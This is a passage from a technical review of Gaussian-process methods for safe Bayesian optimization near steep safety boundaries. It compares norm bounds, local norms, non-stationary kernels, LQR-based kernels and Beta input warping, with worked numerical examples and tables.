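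‖g‖ ∝ (ℓ/w)^ν.

For ν = 5/2, halving the width of an already steep drop multiplies the norm by 5.7. Between w = ℓ and w = ℓ/20, the norm grows by less than the formula's factor of 20^2.5, or about 1,800. The formula describes only the part of the norm that comes from steepness, and at w = ℓ most of the norm comes from the function's height. The table gives the full norm of tanh(x/w) on an interval that extends two lengthscales on either side of the drop.

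| Width of the drop | Matérn 3/2 | Matérn 5/2 | Squared exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = ℓ | 1.5 | 1.5 | infinite |
| w = ℓ/5 | 3.3 | 6.6 | infinite |
| w = ℓ/10 | 7.6 | 33 | infinite |
| w = ℓ/20 | 21 | 182 | infinite |

The actual increase is about 120-fold for Matérn 5/2 and about 14-fold for Matérn 3/2. A rougher kernel is therefore much better suited to a steep drop, though its band widens faster away from the data.

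A steep boundary severely limits exploration. Take the Matérn 5/2 kernel and a noise-free reading of 1 on the plateau, so that the multiplier equals the norm. The rule certifies points up to 0.49 lengthscales away with the gentle drop (w = ℓ, B = 1.5), but only up to 0.0043 lengthscales away with the steep one (w = ℓ/20, B = 182), which is less than a tenth of the steep drop's width. This applies at every point of the plateau, however far from the drop, because the band uses the same B everywhere.

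A shorter lengthscale lowers B but helps little. With the lengthscale reduced to w, the norm of the same function on the same interval is only 5.9, but the first step is just 0.0066 of the original lengthscale. The steep boundary requires either a shorter lengthscale or a larger multiplier, and both make the steps on the plateau smaller.

LoSBO, an algorithm proposed by Fiedler and colleagues, drops the norm from the safety test and uses the GP only to choose informative trials. To check whether a new point is safe, it takes a measured value and subtracts an allowance for noise and L times the distance to the new point, where L is a known upper limit on the slope. Engineers can sometimes obtain L from physics or a detailed simulation.

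For tanh(x/w) the steepest slope is 1/w, so a noise-free reading of 1 certifies every point within a distance w, about twelve times as far as the norm bound with B = 182. The slope limit L grows only in proportion to 1/w. But L is a single number set by the steepest part of the function, and under this rule further readings on the plateau never lengthen the step.

### Local norms

If the steep strip causes the trouble, an obvious remedy is to measure roughness only in the region where the algorithm is working. This can never increase the norm, because the norm of a function restricted to a smaller region is the smallest norm of any function on the whole domain that agrees with it there.

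The norm can be much smaller on an interval that stops before the drop. For tanh(x/w) with w = ℓ/20 and the Matérn 5/2 kernel, the norm is 182 on the full interval and 1.4 on the part that ends 0.2 lengthscales before the centre of the drop.

Tokmak and colleagues built a safe optimization algorithm on this idea. They expect the roughest behaviour in unsafe areas, so they argue that even the true global norm can make exploration too cautious. Their method places several cubes of increasing size around each tested input, estimates a separate norm limit for each cube and certifies points within it. It also keeps the full domain as a region. It then tests the candidate with the widest error band across all regions. Because each cube has its own grid, the method can use a much finer grid in problems with many parameters.

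The algorithm makes the estimate by simulation. In each region it generates 1,000 random functions that match the readings to within the noise, and computes their norms. It discards a few of the largest norms, then uses either the largest that remains or the value predicted by a neural network trained on artificial examples, whichever is higher. In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate fell below the true norm in two cases, or 1 per cent, when the researchers had allowed 10 per cent.

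On an artificial function with norm 5, SafeOpt made unsafe trials with B set to 1 and failed to find the best setting in the available trials with B set to 25. The new algorithm found the best setting and stayed safe. It also stayed safe on all six simulated robot problems while improving the reward on each, including the two with six and eight parameters where SafeOpt had made little progress. On a real rotary pendulum, it improved the controller over 30 trials without a failure.

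The readings may not reveal a nearby cliff. If the stretch in the tanh example ends 0.1 lengthscales before the centre of the drop instead of 0.2, its norm rises from 1.4 to 16, although the function has only fallen from 1.00 to 0.96. Measurement noise could easily hide that change. A cube around the last safe trial also includes untested ground beyond it. If the drop lies inside the cube, the correct limit for the cube is the large one, even though every reading so far is consistent with the small one.

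The guarantee covers this case only by assuming that the true function's norm and the norms of the simulated functions come from the same probability distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this places a prior on the unknown function and that they are "essentially" in the Bayesian setting. Their simulated functions are sums of kernel bumps of equal width with random weights, so few of them are likely to stay flat across several readings and then drop sharply. The functions in the 200-function test were also sums of such bumps, so that test did not establish how reliable the method is at the edge of a plateau. The estimate replaces a guess about B with a guess about what kinds of function occur, which may well be easier to make, but an engineer who expects steep drops would want to include some functions with them in the simulation.

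### How fast a Gaussian prior can learn an uneven function

So far the kernel has been stationary and the user has had to supply B. Statisticians have studied the more general question of whether any Gaussian prior can learn the flat and rough parts of a function equally well when nobody knows in advance where the rough parts are. For a function of uniform smoothness α, the best achievable error with n noisy readings shrinks like n to the power −α/(2α + 1), so smoother functions are easier to learn.

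In *Ideal Bayesian Spatial Adaptation*, Ročková and Rousseau (2021) consider a function with low smoothness α₁ on the left half of an interval and higher smoothness α₂ on the right. Their example joins a continuous-time random walk path to a constant. They analyse three Gaussian priors that build the function from wavelets, small step-shaped pieces at many scales and positions. Each prior has one parameter that is learned from the data: the finest scale allowed, the overall size of the pieces, or how fast their size shrinks at finer scales.

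All three adapt to the rougher half. Apart from logarithmic factors, and provided the second prior is not too rough, the error over the whole interval shrinks at the rate for α₁. More surprisingly, if the left half is as rough as α₁ allows, the error on the smooth half alone doesn't shrink faster by any power of n. The single learned parameter has to fit both halves, just as a single lengthscale does.

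Two other kinds of prior avoid this. One fits a decision tree that splits the interval more finely where the data warrant it, and the other sets most wavelet coefficients to exactly zero. Ročková and Rousseau prove that both achieve the appropriate rate at every point, up to a logarithmic factor for the tree.

Their negative result concerns three particular priors. Agapiou and Wang (2021), in *Laplace priors and spatial inhomogeneity in Bayesian inverse problems*, prove a limit for all Gaussian priors with mean zero, including those with non-stationary kernels, as long as the user fixes the kernel before seeing the data. The theorem applies to Besov classes, families of functions that may be flat in some places and vary sharply in others. One such class is the infinite mixtures of Gaussian bumps, some of which can be far narrower than others. For this class, the best possible method's error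 shrinks like n^(−1/3), but no Gaussian prior can guarantee a rate better than n^(−1/4).

The best method needs 1,000 times as many readings to cut the error to a tenth, and a Gaussian prior needs 10,000 times as many. The ratio between the two rates is 2.2 at n = 10,000 but only 1.3 at n = 30, a typical number of readings for a safe tuning experiment. The rates omit constants and describe large n, so we can infer almost nothing from them about an experiment that small.

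The proof of this limit relies on the fact that, with a fixed kernel, the posterior mean is linear in the data, so doubling every reading doubles the prediction. Earlier work had shown that linear methods cannot reach the best rate over these classes. A linear method sets the amount of smoothing at each place without using the readings, and the rough part could be anywhere. Methods that reach the best rate use the readings to decide where to smooth less.

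The theorem requires one prior to work for every function in the class, so it does not limit an engineer who knows roughly where the cliff is and designs the kernel to match. It also does not cover a kernel learned from the data, because the prediction is then no longer linear. But the three priors of Ročková and Rousseau are learned in this sense and still fail, so the learned part probably has to vary with position.

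Alternatively, the user can give up the Gaussian prior. Laplace priors, which allow a few large wavelet coefficients among many small ones, reach the best rate when the function is smooth enough in the Besov sense. *Adaptive inference over Besov spaces in the white noise model* (Agapiou and Savva, 2022) shows that these priors still reach or nearly reach the best rate when tuned automatically, whether or not the function is equally smooth everywhere. But Laplace priors lack the simple formulas for the mean and standard deviation that make GPs convenient for safe learning.

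### Error rates are not safety guarantees

None of these rates determines whether an error band contains the true function at a particular boundary. Both negative results measure error as a root mean square over an interval. Suppose a prediction is perfect except that it places a cliff of height 2 a thousandth of the interval too far along. Its root-mean-square error is only 0.06, but within that thousandth it is wrong by 2 and classifies unsafe settings as safe. A slow rate doesn't imply unsafe certification either, because a GP that learns slowly is still cautious if its band is wide enough.

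Accurate prediction and reliable error bands can conflict. *Minimax and Adaptive Inference in Nonparametric Function Estimation* (Cai, 2012) reports that a single method can often predict almost as well as if it knew how smooth the function was, but that adapting confidence intervals to unknown smoothness is "essentially impossible" in many common settings. An interval centred on the best adaptive prediction generally either misses the truth too often or is longer than necessary. A method that narrows its error band because the readings look smooth therefore risks missing the truth too often, and more sophisticated prediction cannot remove that risk.

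Extra assumptions can make adaptive bands possible. Ročková and Rousseau use their tree prior to construct a band that is wider where the function is rougher, and they prove that the band contains the whole function with probability approaching one. The proof requires local self-similarity, which means that the function's roughness at each point must be visible at every sufficiently fine scale. A perfectly flat plateau violates this condition because it has no variation at fine scales.

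These theorems also assume readings from the whole interval, including the rough part, whereas a safe learner may have none from beyond the edge of the plateau when it decides whether to take the next step. In that case, the width of the band beyond the edge depends almost entirely on the prior.

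## Kernels whose lengthscale changes with position

An engineer who knows roughly where a safety function turns steep can build that knowledge into the kernel by using a long lengthscale on the plateau and a short one near the drop. Otherwise, the engineer can try to estimate the changing lengthscale from data. In both cases only k(x, x') changes, and the GP's formulas for the mean and standard deviation stay the same. These kernels usually have more parameters, and a long lengthscale in the wrong place makes the GP as overconfident as before.

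### The Gibbs kernel

Replacing the constant ℓ with a function ℓ(x) does not always give a valid kernel. Suppose the lengthscale is 1 on the plateau and 0.05 on the steep side, and the exponential uses the average of the two points' squared lengthscales. A plateau point close to the border would then have a correlation of about 0.99 with each of two steep points that are 0.1 apart, but those two points would have a correlation of only 0.14 with each other. No random variables can have these correlations, because two variables that are almost perfectly correlated with a third must also be strongly correlated with each other.

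M. N. Gibbs solved this problem in a 1997 thesis with a kernel that has an extra factor in front:

k(x, x') = √( 2ℓ(x)ℓ(x') / (ℓ(x)² + ℓ(x')²) ) · exp( −(x − x')² / (ℓ(x)² + ℓ(x')²) )

If the two lengthscales are equal, the prefactor is one and the formula becomes the ordinary squared exponential. *Spatial Modelling Using a New Class of Nonstationary Covariance Functions* (Paciorek and Schervish, 2005) describes a construction that explains the prefactor. Random noise is spread along the input axis, and the function's value at x is a weighted sum of the noise near x. The weights follow a bell curve centred at x, with width proportional to ℓ(x). Two values are correlated to the extent that their bell curves overlap. A wide curve and a narrow one overlap only partly even when they share a centre, and the prefactor measures this overlap.

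The table compares three correlations at the same distance r. The last column gives the correlation between a point on the plateau and a point on the steep side.

| Distance r | Both lengthscales 1 | Both lengthscales 0.05 | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The correlation between the two points never exceeds 0.32, however close they are. After a reading of 1, the certification rule with c = 2 requires a correlation of at least 0.89. The prefactor alone falls below that value when one lengthscale is more than twice the other, so a single reading of 1 cannot certify any point whose lengthscale differs from the tested point's by more than a factor of two.

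Suppose the user switches from the long lengthscale to the short one at x = 0.18, just before the plateau ends in a cliff at x = 0.2. A reading of 1 at x = 0 then certifies the whole plateau up to 0.18 in one step and nothing beyond it. At x = 0.3 the GP predicts 0.29 with a standard deviation of 0.96, so the true value of −1 is only 1.3 standard deviations away, compared with 6.7 under the stationary kernel with ℓ = 1. Even ten noise-free readings taken just before x = 0.18 would leave a standard deviation of 0.87 just beyond it.

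The same protection can stop the learner too early. The region between x = 0.18 and x = 0.2 is safe, but the learner can never certify it from readings of 1 on the plateau. If the lengthscale changes gradually, the learner can continue, but in shorter steps. For example, if the lengthscale falls from 1 at x = 0 to 0.05 at x = 0.2 by the same percentage per unit of distance, the first step is 0.046, roughly the distance over which the lengthscale halves.

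The result depends on where the user places the change in lengthscale. If the user expects it at x = 0.3 instead of 0.18, the rule certifies every point up to 0.3, although the function is already negative beyond 0.225, and the error at 0.3 is again 6.7 standard deviations. The last column of the table shows a second, subtler problem, which is that a steep point has a higher correlation with a plateau point half a unit away than with another steep point 0.1 away. Readings from far back on the plateau therefore pull the prediction on the steep side towards the plateau's safe values.

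### Several inputs and rougher functions

With several inputs, the function may vary quickly in one direction and slowly in another, and that direction may itself change from place to place. Paciorek and Schervish, in *Nonstationary Covariance Functions for Gaussian Process Regression*, therefore replace the lengthscale with a matrix Σ(x), which describes the width and orientation of the bell curve at x. For points xᵢ and xⱼ with matrices Σᵢ and Σⱼ, a scaled squared distance takes the place of r²:

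Q = (xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ ( (Σᵢ + Σⱼ)/2 )⁻¹ (xᵢ − xⱼ)

and the correlation is

|Σᵢ|^¼ |Σⱼ|^¼ |(Σᵢ + Σⱼ)/2|^(−½) · R(√Q),

where R is an ordinary stationary correlation function. In one dimension, with R(√Q) = exp(−Q) and Σ = 2ℓ², this is the Gibbs kernel.

Their theorem allows any R that is a valid correlation function in every number of dimensions, which includes the Matérn family. This matters for safety because the Gibbs kernel produces infinitely differentiable functions when the matrices change smoothly, so it keeps the excessive smoothness that Karvonen and Oates criticize in the squared exponential. The Matérn version also lets the lengthscale change, but without assuming infinite differentiability.

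The number of unknowns grows quickly. Paciorek and Schervish build each matrix from several unknown functions of position, each with its own GP prior. This takes four functions for two inputs and eight for three. Each function has a value at every tested input, so in a tuning experiment with two gains and 30 trials, the kernel has 120 unknown values, compared with two lengthscales for a stationary kernel. The GP priors correlate neighbouring values, so the effective number is smaller. Paciorek and Schervish still think their construction is probably infeasible beyond about five inputs, and they warn in the 2005 paper that fitting such a kernel by optimization risks overfitting.

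They tested the Matérn version on three functions of one variable, with 50 noisy data sets for each. The table gives the mean squared error as a fraction of the function's variance. A free-knot spline is a chain of polynomial pieces joined at points that the method chooses based on the data.

| Method | Smooth function | Unevenly varying function | Function with a sharp jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary GP | 0.0083 | 0.026 | 0.071 |
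| Non-stationary GP | 0.0083 | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.0082 | 0.011 | 0.015 |
| Free-knot spline | 0.0081 | 0.012 | 0.0050 |

The changing lengthscale did not increase the error on the smooth function and cut the error at the jump by almost two thirds, but the spline's error at the jump was only a fifth of that reduced error. Paciorek and Schervish attribute this to their prior, which makes the matrices change smoothly, so the lengthscale cannot shrink fast enough at a jump. A steep boundary is similar to a jump, so a safe learner would face the same limitation. Moustapha and Sudret make the stronger claim that kernels with input-dependent parameters cannot handle discontinuities at all.

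### Estimating the lengthscale function

In *Non-Stationary Gaussian Process Regression with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, Heinonen, Mannerström and colleagues (2015) start from the Gibbs kernel in one dimension and let the prior variance and noise level change with position, as well as the lengthscale. They put a GP prior on the logarithm of each of these three functions, which keeps the values positive. Each prior has its own mean, scale and lengthscale, making nine settings in total. The priors' lengthscales matter most, because they control how quickly the three functions can change, and Heinonen and colleagues suggest choosing them from prior knowledge.

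Thirty readings then involve 90 unknown values, one for each function at each tested input. At other inputs, the method extrapolates. Its simplest version treats the most likely lengthscale at a new point as known, which Heinonen and colleagues consider sufficient when the readings are dense. But a safe learner needs predictions beyond its last reading, where this shortcut leaves out the uncertainty that matters most. A later section discusses whether anyone can learn the lengthscale function without readings from the unsafe side.

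The researchers tested several versions on eight data sets and scored each on its squared error and the negative log probability density it assigned to held-out readings. A lower density score is better, and a confident mistake raises it sharply. On a data set with a jump, a varying lengthscale improved the density score from −0.32 to −0.72. A varying prior variance with a constant lengthscale worsened it to 1.04, although the squared error was slightly lower than the stationary GP's. Since the predictions were about as accurate, the worse density score must have come from the error bars, which were probably too narrow around the jump.

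A varying lengthscale can cause the same problem. On data whose lengthscale, prior variance and noise level all changed with position, the stationary GP scored −1.25 (lower is better). A GP that let only the lengthscale vary scored −0.34, with almost the same squared error, and one that let all three vary scored −1.79. A model that can vary only one of these may fit changes in the noise as changes in the function, and its error bars can then be worse than those of a stationary model.

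The data may also support several lengthscale functions. For one data set, Heinonen and colleagues found that some plausible lengthscale functions made the curve zigzag in two stretches, while others made it zigzag in only one or neither. The single most probable solution zigzagged in both. Their sampling method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, keeps many plausible lengthscale functions and averages their predictions, so differences between the predictions widen the uncertainty band. The single solution scored slightly better on average, but averaging still seems preferable for a safety decision, because relying on one wrong lengthscale function is enough to certify an unsafe point.

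### Dividing the input space into regions

Another approach cuts the input space into regions and gives each its own stationary kernel. Gramacy and Lee's treed GP, which the survey by Booth and colleagues covers, makes the cuts with a decision tree. Each cut is a threshold on one input, so every border is parallel to an axis. For the re-entering rocket booster, a typical tree first splits the data at 1.45 times the speed of sound and then splits the slower part at an angle of attack of 10 degrees. The method samples many trees and averages their predictions to account for uncertainty about where to cut.

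Each region has its own kernel parameters, which for three inputs are three lengthscales, a prior variance and a noise level. Each cut adds two more parameters, the input to split on and the threshold. The rocket's three regions therefore need at least 19 parameters, compared with five for a stationary GP. In a tuning experiment with 30 trials, each region would have about ten readings to estimate its five kernel parameters.

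Within a single tree, values on opposite sides of a cut are independent, so readings on one side don't help predict values on the other. Booth and colleagues illustrate this with the Higdon function. Its straight right half made it obvious that the readings contained no noise, but the treed GP had to estimate the noise separately in the left half, where real variation could easily look like noise. Martinez-Cantin had a related problem in preliminary tests of treed GPs for optimization. With few samples per region, the calculations became numerically unstable. Raising the noise term fixed that but made the results considerably less accurate.

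Independence between regions also prevents a safe learner's certified set from ever crossing a cut, even where the other side is safe. A region without readings keeps its prior mean of zero and its full standard deviation, so its lower confidence bound is negative throughout. Averaging over trees relaxes this restriction somewhat, because the sampled trees place the cut in different positions.

The kernel of Paciorek and Schervish allows regional lengthscales without splitting the data. In a 2005 paper, they modelled one year's precipitation at 217 weather stations in Colorado, which is mountainous in the west and flat in the east. They estimated separate kernel parameters for each half and joined them with their formula, so stations in both halves still contributed to every prediction. The lengthscales were much shorter in the west. A stationary kernel fitted to the whole state had parameters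 close to the western ones, so its predictions for the plains were needlessly uncertain. The joined kernel greatly reduced that uncertainty, but its predictions and standard deviations changed abruptly at the border between the halves.

A stationary fit was cautious in Colorado because the rough half of the state had plenty of stations. A safe learner collects most of its readings on the flat side, so a stationary fit would tend to be overconfident. In Paciorek and Schervish's full Bayesian test on real data, the non-stationary model gave more sensible-looking results but did not predict held-out readings better than a stationary GP. They take this as a sign that complex functions are hard to fit with relatively few observations.

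Bitzer, Meister and Zimmer (2023), in *Hierarchical-Hyperplane Kernels for Actively Learning Gaussian Process Models of Nonstationary Systems*, let the borders run at any angle and make them gradual. Their function is a weighted sum of independent stationary GPs, which gives the kernel

k(x, x') = Σⱼ λⱼ(x) λⱼ(x') kⱼ(x, x').

The weight λⱼ(x) is close to one inside region j and close to zero elsewhere, and the weights at any point sum to one. A tree of hyperplanes (straight lines for two inputs) defines the regions. Each hyperplane contributes a smooth step from zero to one, and multiplying the steps along a path through the tree gives the weight. Because the weights change smoothly, the function is continuous across borders and standard gradient methods can adjust the hyperplanes. All regions share one noise level, so this kernel avoids the treed GP's difficulty with the Higdon function.

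The version with eight regions has 53 parameters for two inputs and 113 for six, compared with four and eight for a stationary kernel. Bitzer and colleagues put priors on all the parameters and average over 100 samples. The priors seem to keep the model simple at first. On a two-dimensional test function that is flat except in one corner, the most probable model used only two of its eight kernels after ten readings and more after 60.

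Their experiments tested active learning, in which the model chooses its own readings to learn the function as quickly as possible. They used the corner function, the rocket simulation and a data set on combustion engine noise with six inputs. Each run started with five random readings. With the hyperplane kernel, the model concentrated its readings in the complicated regions and predicted more accurately than a stationary GP, a treed GP and two kinds of warped model, including a deep Gaussian process, which uses one GP to transform the inputs of another. On the rocket data, a single hyperplane already gave a large improvement. The researchers scored only the accuracy of the predicted mean, and no constraint limited where the algorithm could test.

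A theorem in the same paper shows why such a model can be efficient and how it can become overconfident. Bitzer and colleagues consider sharp, fixed regions and let the lengthscale of one region grow without limit. The most informative set of readings then needs only a tiny patch of that region, because the model treats the function there as constant. If the region really is flat, this saves many trials. If the estimated border lies beyond a cliff, the model will have little uncertainty about the function at the cliff, so it will not select readings to look for it. Bitzer and colleagues stress that identifying the correct regions is crucial for this reason.

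A less obvious problem is that the weights reduce the prior variance near borders between regions. If every regional kernel has a prior variance of 1, the combined prior variance at x is the sum of the squared weights. This is 1 well inside a region but only ½ on a border between two regions, where both weights are ½. The prior standard deviation therefore drops from 1 to 0.71 on the border, and to 0.35 where eight regions meet with equal weights. This narrows the model's uncertainty band on borders between flat and steep regions, where an engineer would probably least want it narrower.

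Martinez-Cantin's kernel avoids that dip because its squared weights add up to one. It combines a global kernel with a local one that moves around the input space. With d inputs, its simplest form needs d lengthscales for each kernel and d coordinates for the position of the local region, or 3d parameters in total. Martinez-Cantin also tried to estimate the region's size from data, but the estimate often shrank until too few readings remained inside to determine a lengthscale, so the published version fixes the size. In optimization problems without safety constraints, the local region tends to move towards the best settings, where the readings accumulate. A safety function's steep boundary may be elsewhere, and the global kernel would then have to cover it.

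Moustapha and Sudret handle true jumps in three stages. They group the readings by input and output together, train a classifier to assign new inputs to a group, and fit a GP within each group. They criticize earlier staged methods for treating each stage's single answer as certain, which makes the final error bars too narrow, so their method uses a probability for each group instead. They also describe a variant in which a single GP receives the group label as an extra input, so the groups can share information. All these variants need readings from both sides of the jump, which a safe learner tries to avoid collecting.

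### A kernel built from a control model

Engineers often know more about a safety function than where it might be steep. For the one-gain controller, the cost has a known formula, and Marco and colleagues built kernels from that formula. Let φ(f) = v(q + rf²) / (1 − (a + bf)²) be the cost with assumed values of a and b.

Their parametric LQR kernel (the name comes from the linear quadratic regulator, the standard solution to this control problem) assumes that the true cost is φ(f) times one unknown random factor with standard deviation s. The kernel follows directly:

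k(f, f') = s² φ(f) φ(f')

This kernel has three parameters, a, b and s, one more than the squared exponential in one dimension. It adapts through its prior standard deviation, s φ(f), instead of its lengthscale. With a = 0.9 and b = 1, the standard deviation is 1.5s at a gain of −0.5 and 51s at a gain of 0.09, so large values are more probable under the prior where the system is close to instability.

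Marco and colleagues fitted it to the same four readings that the squared exponential had fitted poorly. With the correct a and b, the fit was almost perfect, as expected when the kernel already encodes the real system. They then changed the real system to a = 0.8 and b = 0.9 but left the kernel unchanged, so its parameters were off by about 10 per cent, and the fit became visibly worse.

The GP's uncertainty can also be far too small. Under this kernel the costs at all gains are perfectly correlated, so one noise-free reading leaves no uncertainty anywhere. Suppose the kernel assumes a = 0.8 and b = 0.9, the real system has a = 0.9 and b = 1, and the engineer takes one reading at a gain of −0.5 with a noise level of 0.05. At a gain of 0.09 the GP then predicts a cost of 4.7 with a standard deviation of 0.16. The true cost is 51, almost 300 standard deviations away. An operator who tolerates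 costs up to 10 would wrongly conclude with high confidence that this gain is safe. Marco and colleagues would not have tried it, but they are protected by considering only gains that keep every system in an assumed range stable, not by the kernel.

They propose two remedies. The first, a nonparametric LQR kernel, averages φ(f)φ(f') over whole ranges of a and b. Four limits and a variance describe these ranges. The kernel fitted both systems well when the ranges contained them. The second remedy adds a squared exponential kernel to either LQR kernel to represent the difference between the model and reality, which restores some uncertainty away from the readings. But in the example above, this difference is small at most gains and enormous near instability, so the added stationary kernel would again have to use one lengthscale and one variance for both regions.

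The table gives the typical error of the mean in 1,000 simulations with randomly drawn a and b. The averages exclude runs with an error above 5, as did the earlier figures for the squared exponential kernel.

| Readings | LQR kernel, fixed a and b | LQR kernel, refitted a and b | LQR kernel, ranges of a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.98 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 1.02 | 1.09 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.45 | 1.20 |
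| 10 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 1.11 |

With fixed values of a and b, more data hardly helped, because only a single factor was left to learn. Refitting gave by far the best results after five readings but was unreliable before that. With two readings, about 75 per cent of the refitted runs had errors above 5 and do not appear in the average. A safe learner makes its first decisions with that little data, so a fixed range of models would be more prudent until it has more readings.

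The LQR kernels also helped to find good controllers quickly. In 100 optimization runs of three trials each, they consistently came closer to the lowest possible cost than the squared exponential kernel. On a mildly nonlinear system, the chosen controller's cost after two trials exceeded the best cost by 1.34 with the squared exponential and by 0.30 to 0.35 with the LQR kernels. After four trials the squared exponential had caught up. The nonparametric kernel occasionally predicted negative costs, which are impossible under the formula. Marco and colleagues derived the LQR kernels only for systems with one state and one gain, and they leave larger systems for future work.

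### Satellite drag with eight inputs

Booth and colleagues compared several non-stationary methods on a larger problem, a simulator that calculates the atmospheric drag on the Hubble Space Telescope from eight inputs, including the angle of its solar panels. They drew 10,000 runs for training and another 10,000 for testing, and repeated the comparison ten times with new draws. They measured the error of the predicted mean and a score that also takes the predicted uncertainty into account.

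Two methods beat the stationary GP on both measures. The treed GP came first and a deep Gaussian process fitted by sampling came second. The researchers believe the treed GP won because the drag's behaviour changes at certain panel angles, which suits cuts parallel to an axis. The trees did make many of their cuts on panel angle.

Two other methods did worse than the stationary GP. One fits a separate small GP around each point where it makes a prediction. Booth and colleagues explain that its designers aimed mainly for speed on millions of readings, and that non-stationarity was a by-product. The other was a deep Gaussian process fitted with a fast approximation called variational inference, and it performed particularly badly. The researchers say they have no good explanation, but they suspect that the approximation loses too much detail and understates the uncertainty. Deep GPs therefore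 did better or worse than the stationary GP depending on how the researchers fitted them.

With 10,000 training runs, even a model with many parameters has ample data in every region, but a tuning experiment with 30 trials doesn't provide that much. The comparison also included no kernel with a continuous lengthscale function. Booth and colleagues report that ready-made software for such kernels is scarce, and that the R packages they found accept only two inputs.

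## Warping the inputs before applying a stationary kernel

Input warping passes each input through a transformation w and then applies an ordinary stationary kernel, so the lengthscale varies across the original input space without a new kernel. If w stretches the region around a cliff in the function, the cliff becomes a gentle slope in the new coordinates, and one lengthscale can suit the whole function. Engineers do this informally when they search a parameter on a logarithmic scale. Warping methods learn the transformation from data instead of fixing it in advance.

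### New coordinates and the effective lengthscale

Paul Sampson and Peter Guttorp proposed this idea in spatial statistics in 1992. Correlations between environmental monitoring stations depend on terrain and weather as well as distance, so they looked for a distorted map on which correlation would depend only on distance. In *Variance Modeling for Nonstationary Spatial Processes with Temporal Replications*, Damian, Sampson and Guttorp (2003) model the correlation between places x and x' as ρ(‖w(x) − w(x')‖), where ρ is an ordinary function of distance and w is a one-to-one deformation of the map.

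The 1992 method relied on repeated measurements at the same stations, which allow the correlation between each pair of stations to be estimated directly. A tuning experiment usually has one reading per setting, so the deformation has to be inferred from the shape of a single function. Booth and colleagues note in their survey that the 1992 method also treated the estimated deformation as certain.

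Any transformation w gives a valid kernel k(w(x), w(x')), because this is just the stationary kernel evaluated at other points. It therefore needs no correction like the prefactor of the Gibbs kernel. For two nearby inputs at distance r, the distance in the new coordinates is approximately |w'(x)| r, where w'(x) is the slope of the warp. The squared exponential correlation is then approximately exp(−w'(x)² r² / 2ℓ²), which is the ordinary formula with the lengthscale

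ℓ_eff(x) = ℓ / |w'(x)|.

This is the effective lengthscale. Where the warp has slope 20, the GP behaves as if its lengthscale were a twentieth of ℓ.

For the plateau that ends at x = 0.2 and becomes unsafe at 0.225, suppose ℓ = 1 and the warp has slope 1 up to x = 0.18 and slope 20 beyond it. A noise-free reading of 1 at x = 0 certifies everything within 0.47 in the warped coordinates, which reaches x = 0.195. A second reading of 1 there extends the certified zone to x = 0.2249, just short of the unsafe region. The Gibbs kernel with the same two lengthscales could not certify anything beyond x = 0.18. The warp lets the learner continue, in steps about a twentieth as long, because correlation falls off gradually across the change instead of dropping at once. As with the Gibbs kernel, this works only if the user puts the change in the right place.

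### The Beta warp

Snoek, Swersky and colleagues (2014), in *Input Warping for Bayesian Optimization of Non-Stationary Functions*, made the idea practical for small experiments by giving each input only two warp parameters. They first rescale every input to run from 0 to 1. Each input then passes through the cumulative distribution function of a Beta distribution,

w(x) = ∫₀ˣ uᵃ⁻¹(1 − u)ᵇ⁻¹ du / B(a, b),

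where the constant B(a, b) makes w(1) equal to 1. With a = b = 1 the warp changes nothing. Other values give curves shaped like a logarithm or an exponential, or an S-shape that stretches the middle of the range and squeezes the ends.

The researchers give a and b log-normal priors, so log a and log b follow Gaussian distributions. In their experiments, both Gaussians have mean 0 and variance 0.75, which centres the prior on no warp. They draw many plausible combinations of a, b and the ordinary kernel parameters by slice sampling, a standard way of drawing from a distribution known only up to a constant, and average over the draws rather than committing to a single warp. The base kernel is the Matérn 5/2.

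They tested the method on five standard problems in which an optimizer searches for the settings with the lowest loss. The table compares it with the same GP optimizer without warping and with two optimizers that use other models, SMAC (a random forest) and TPE (a density estimator). Each figure is the average of ten runs, and lower is better.

| Problem | SMAC | TPE | GP without warp | Evaluations for these three | GP with warp | Evaluations |
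|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin test function (minimum 0.398) | 0.655 | 0.526 | 0.398 | 200 | 0.398 | 40 |
| Hartmann test function, six inputs (minimum −3.322) | −2.977 | −2.823 | −3.133 | 200 | −3.317 | 100 |
| Logistic regression | 8.6 | 8.2 | 7.3 | 100 | 6.88 | 40 |
| Topic model | 1269.6 | 1271.5 | 1272.6 | 50 | 1266.2 | 50 |
| Support vector machine | 24.1 | 24.2 | 24.6 | 100 | 24.1 | 100 |

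The warped GP matched or beat every competing method, in one case with a fifth of the evaluations. On logistic regression, it learned logarithm-like warps for three of the four inputs and left the fourth unwarped, which is roughly what an expert would have chosen.

These results measure optimization speed. No optimizer had to avoid bad settings, and the researchers did not check whether the error bars contained the true function. The optimizer also takes most of its readings near the best settings, where Snoek and colleagues expect the lengthscale to be short, but a safety function may be steepest elsewhere.

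### A steep boundary in the middle of the range

Snoek and colleagues describe their method as a remedy for "mild" variations in lengthscale. When a = b, the warp's slope at the middle of the interval is about 2√(a/π). For a = b = 5 the slope is 2.5, so the effective lengthscale there is 2.5 times shorter than ℓ. Because the slope grows only with the square root of a, shortening the lengthscale 20-fold requires a = b ≈ 314.

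Both of this warp's parameters are 314, which is 6.6 standard deviations from the centre of the default prior on the log scale. The readings would have to be about 10¹⁹ times more probable under this warp than under no warp for the two to be equally plausible. The default prior therefore nearly rules out a cliff, but a user who expects one can choose a different prior, as the paper encourages.

The slope of the warp determines how many steps it can save. The warped interval always has length one, so crossing it in steps the size of the first takes 1/(0.47ℓ) steps. If the effective lengthscale at the cliff has to be 0.05, a warp with slope 2.5 there allows ℓ to be 2.5 times as long, which reduces the number of steps by the same factor. In the table, each column has an effective lengthscale of 0.05 at x = 0.5.

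| | No warp, ℓ = 0.05 | a = b = 5, ℓ = 0.12 | a = b = 314, ℓ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective lengthscale at x = 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| at x = 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.2 |
| at x = 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 18,000 |
| at x = 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | more than 10⁵⁰ |
| at x = 0.1 | 0.05 | 3.0 | more than 10⁵⁰ |
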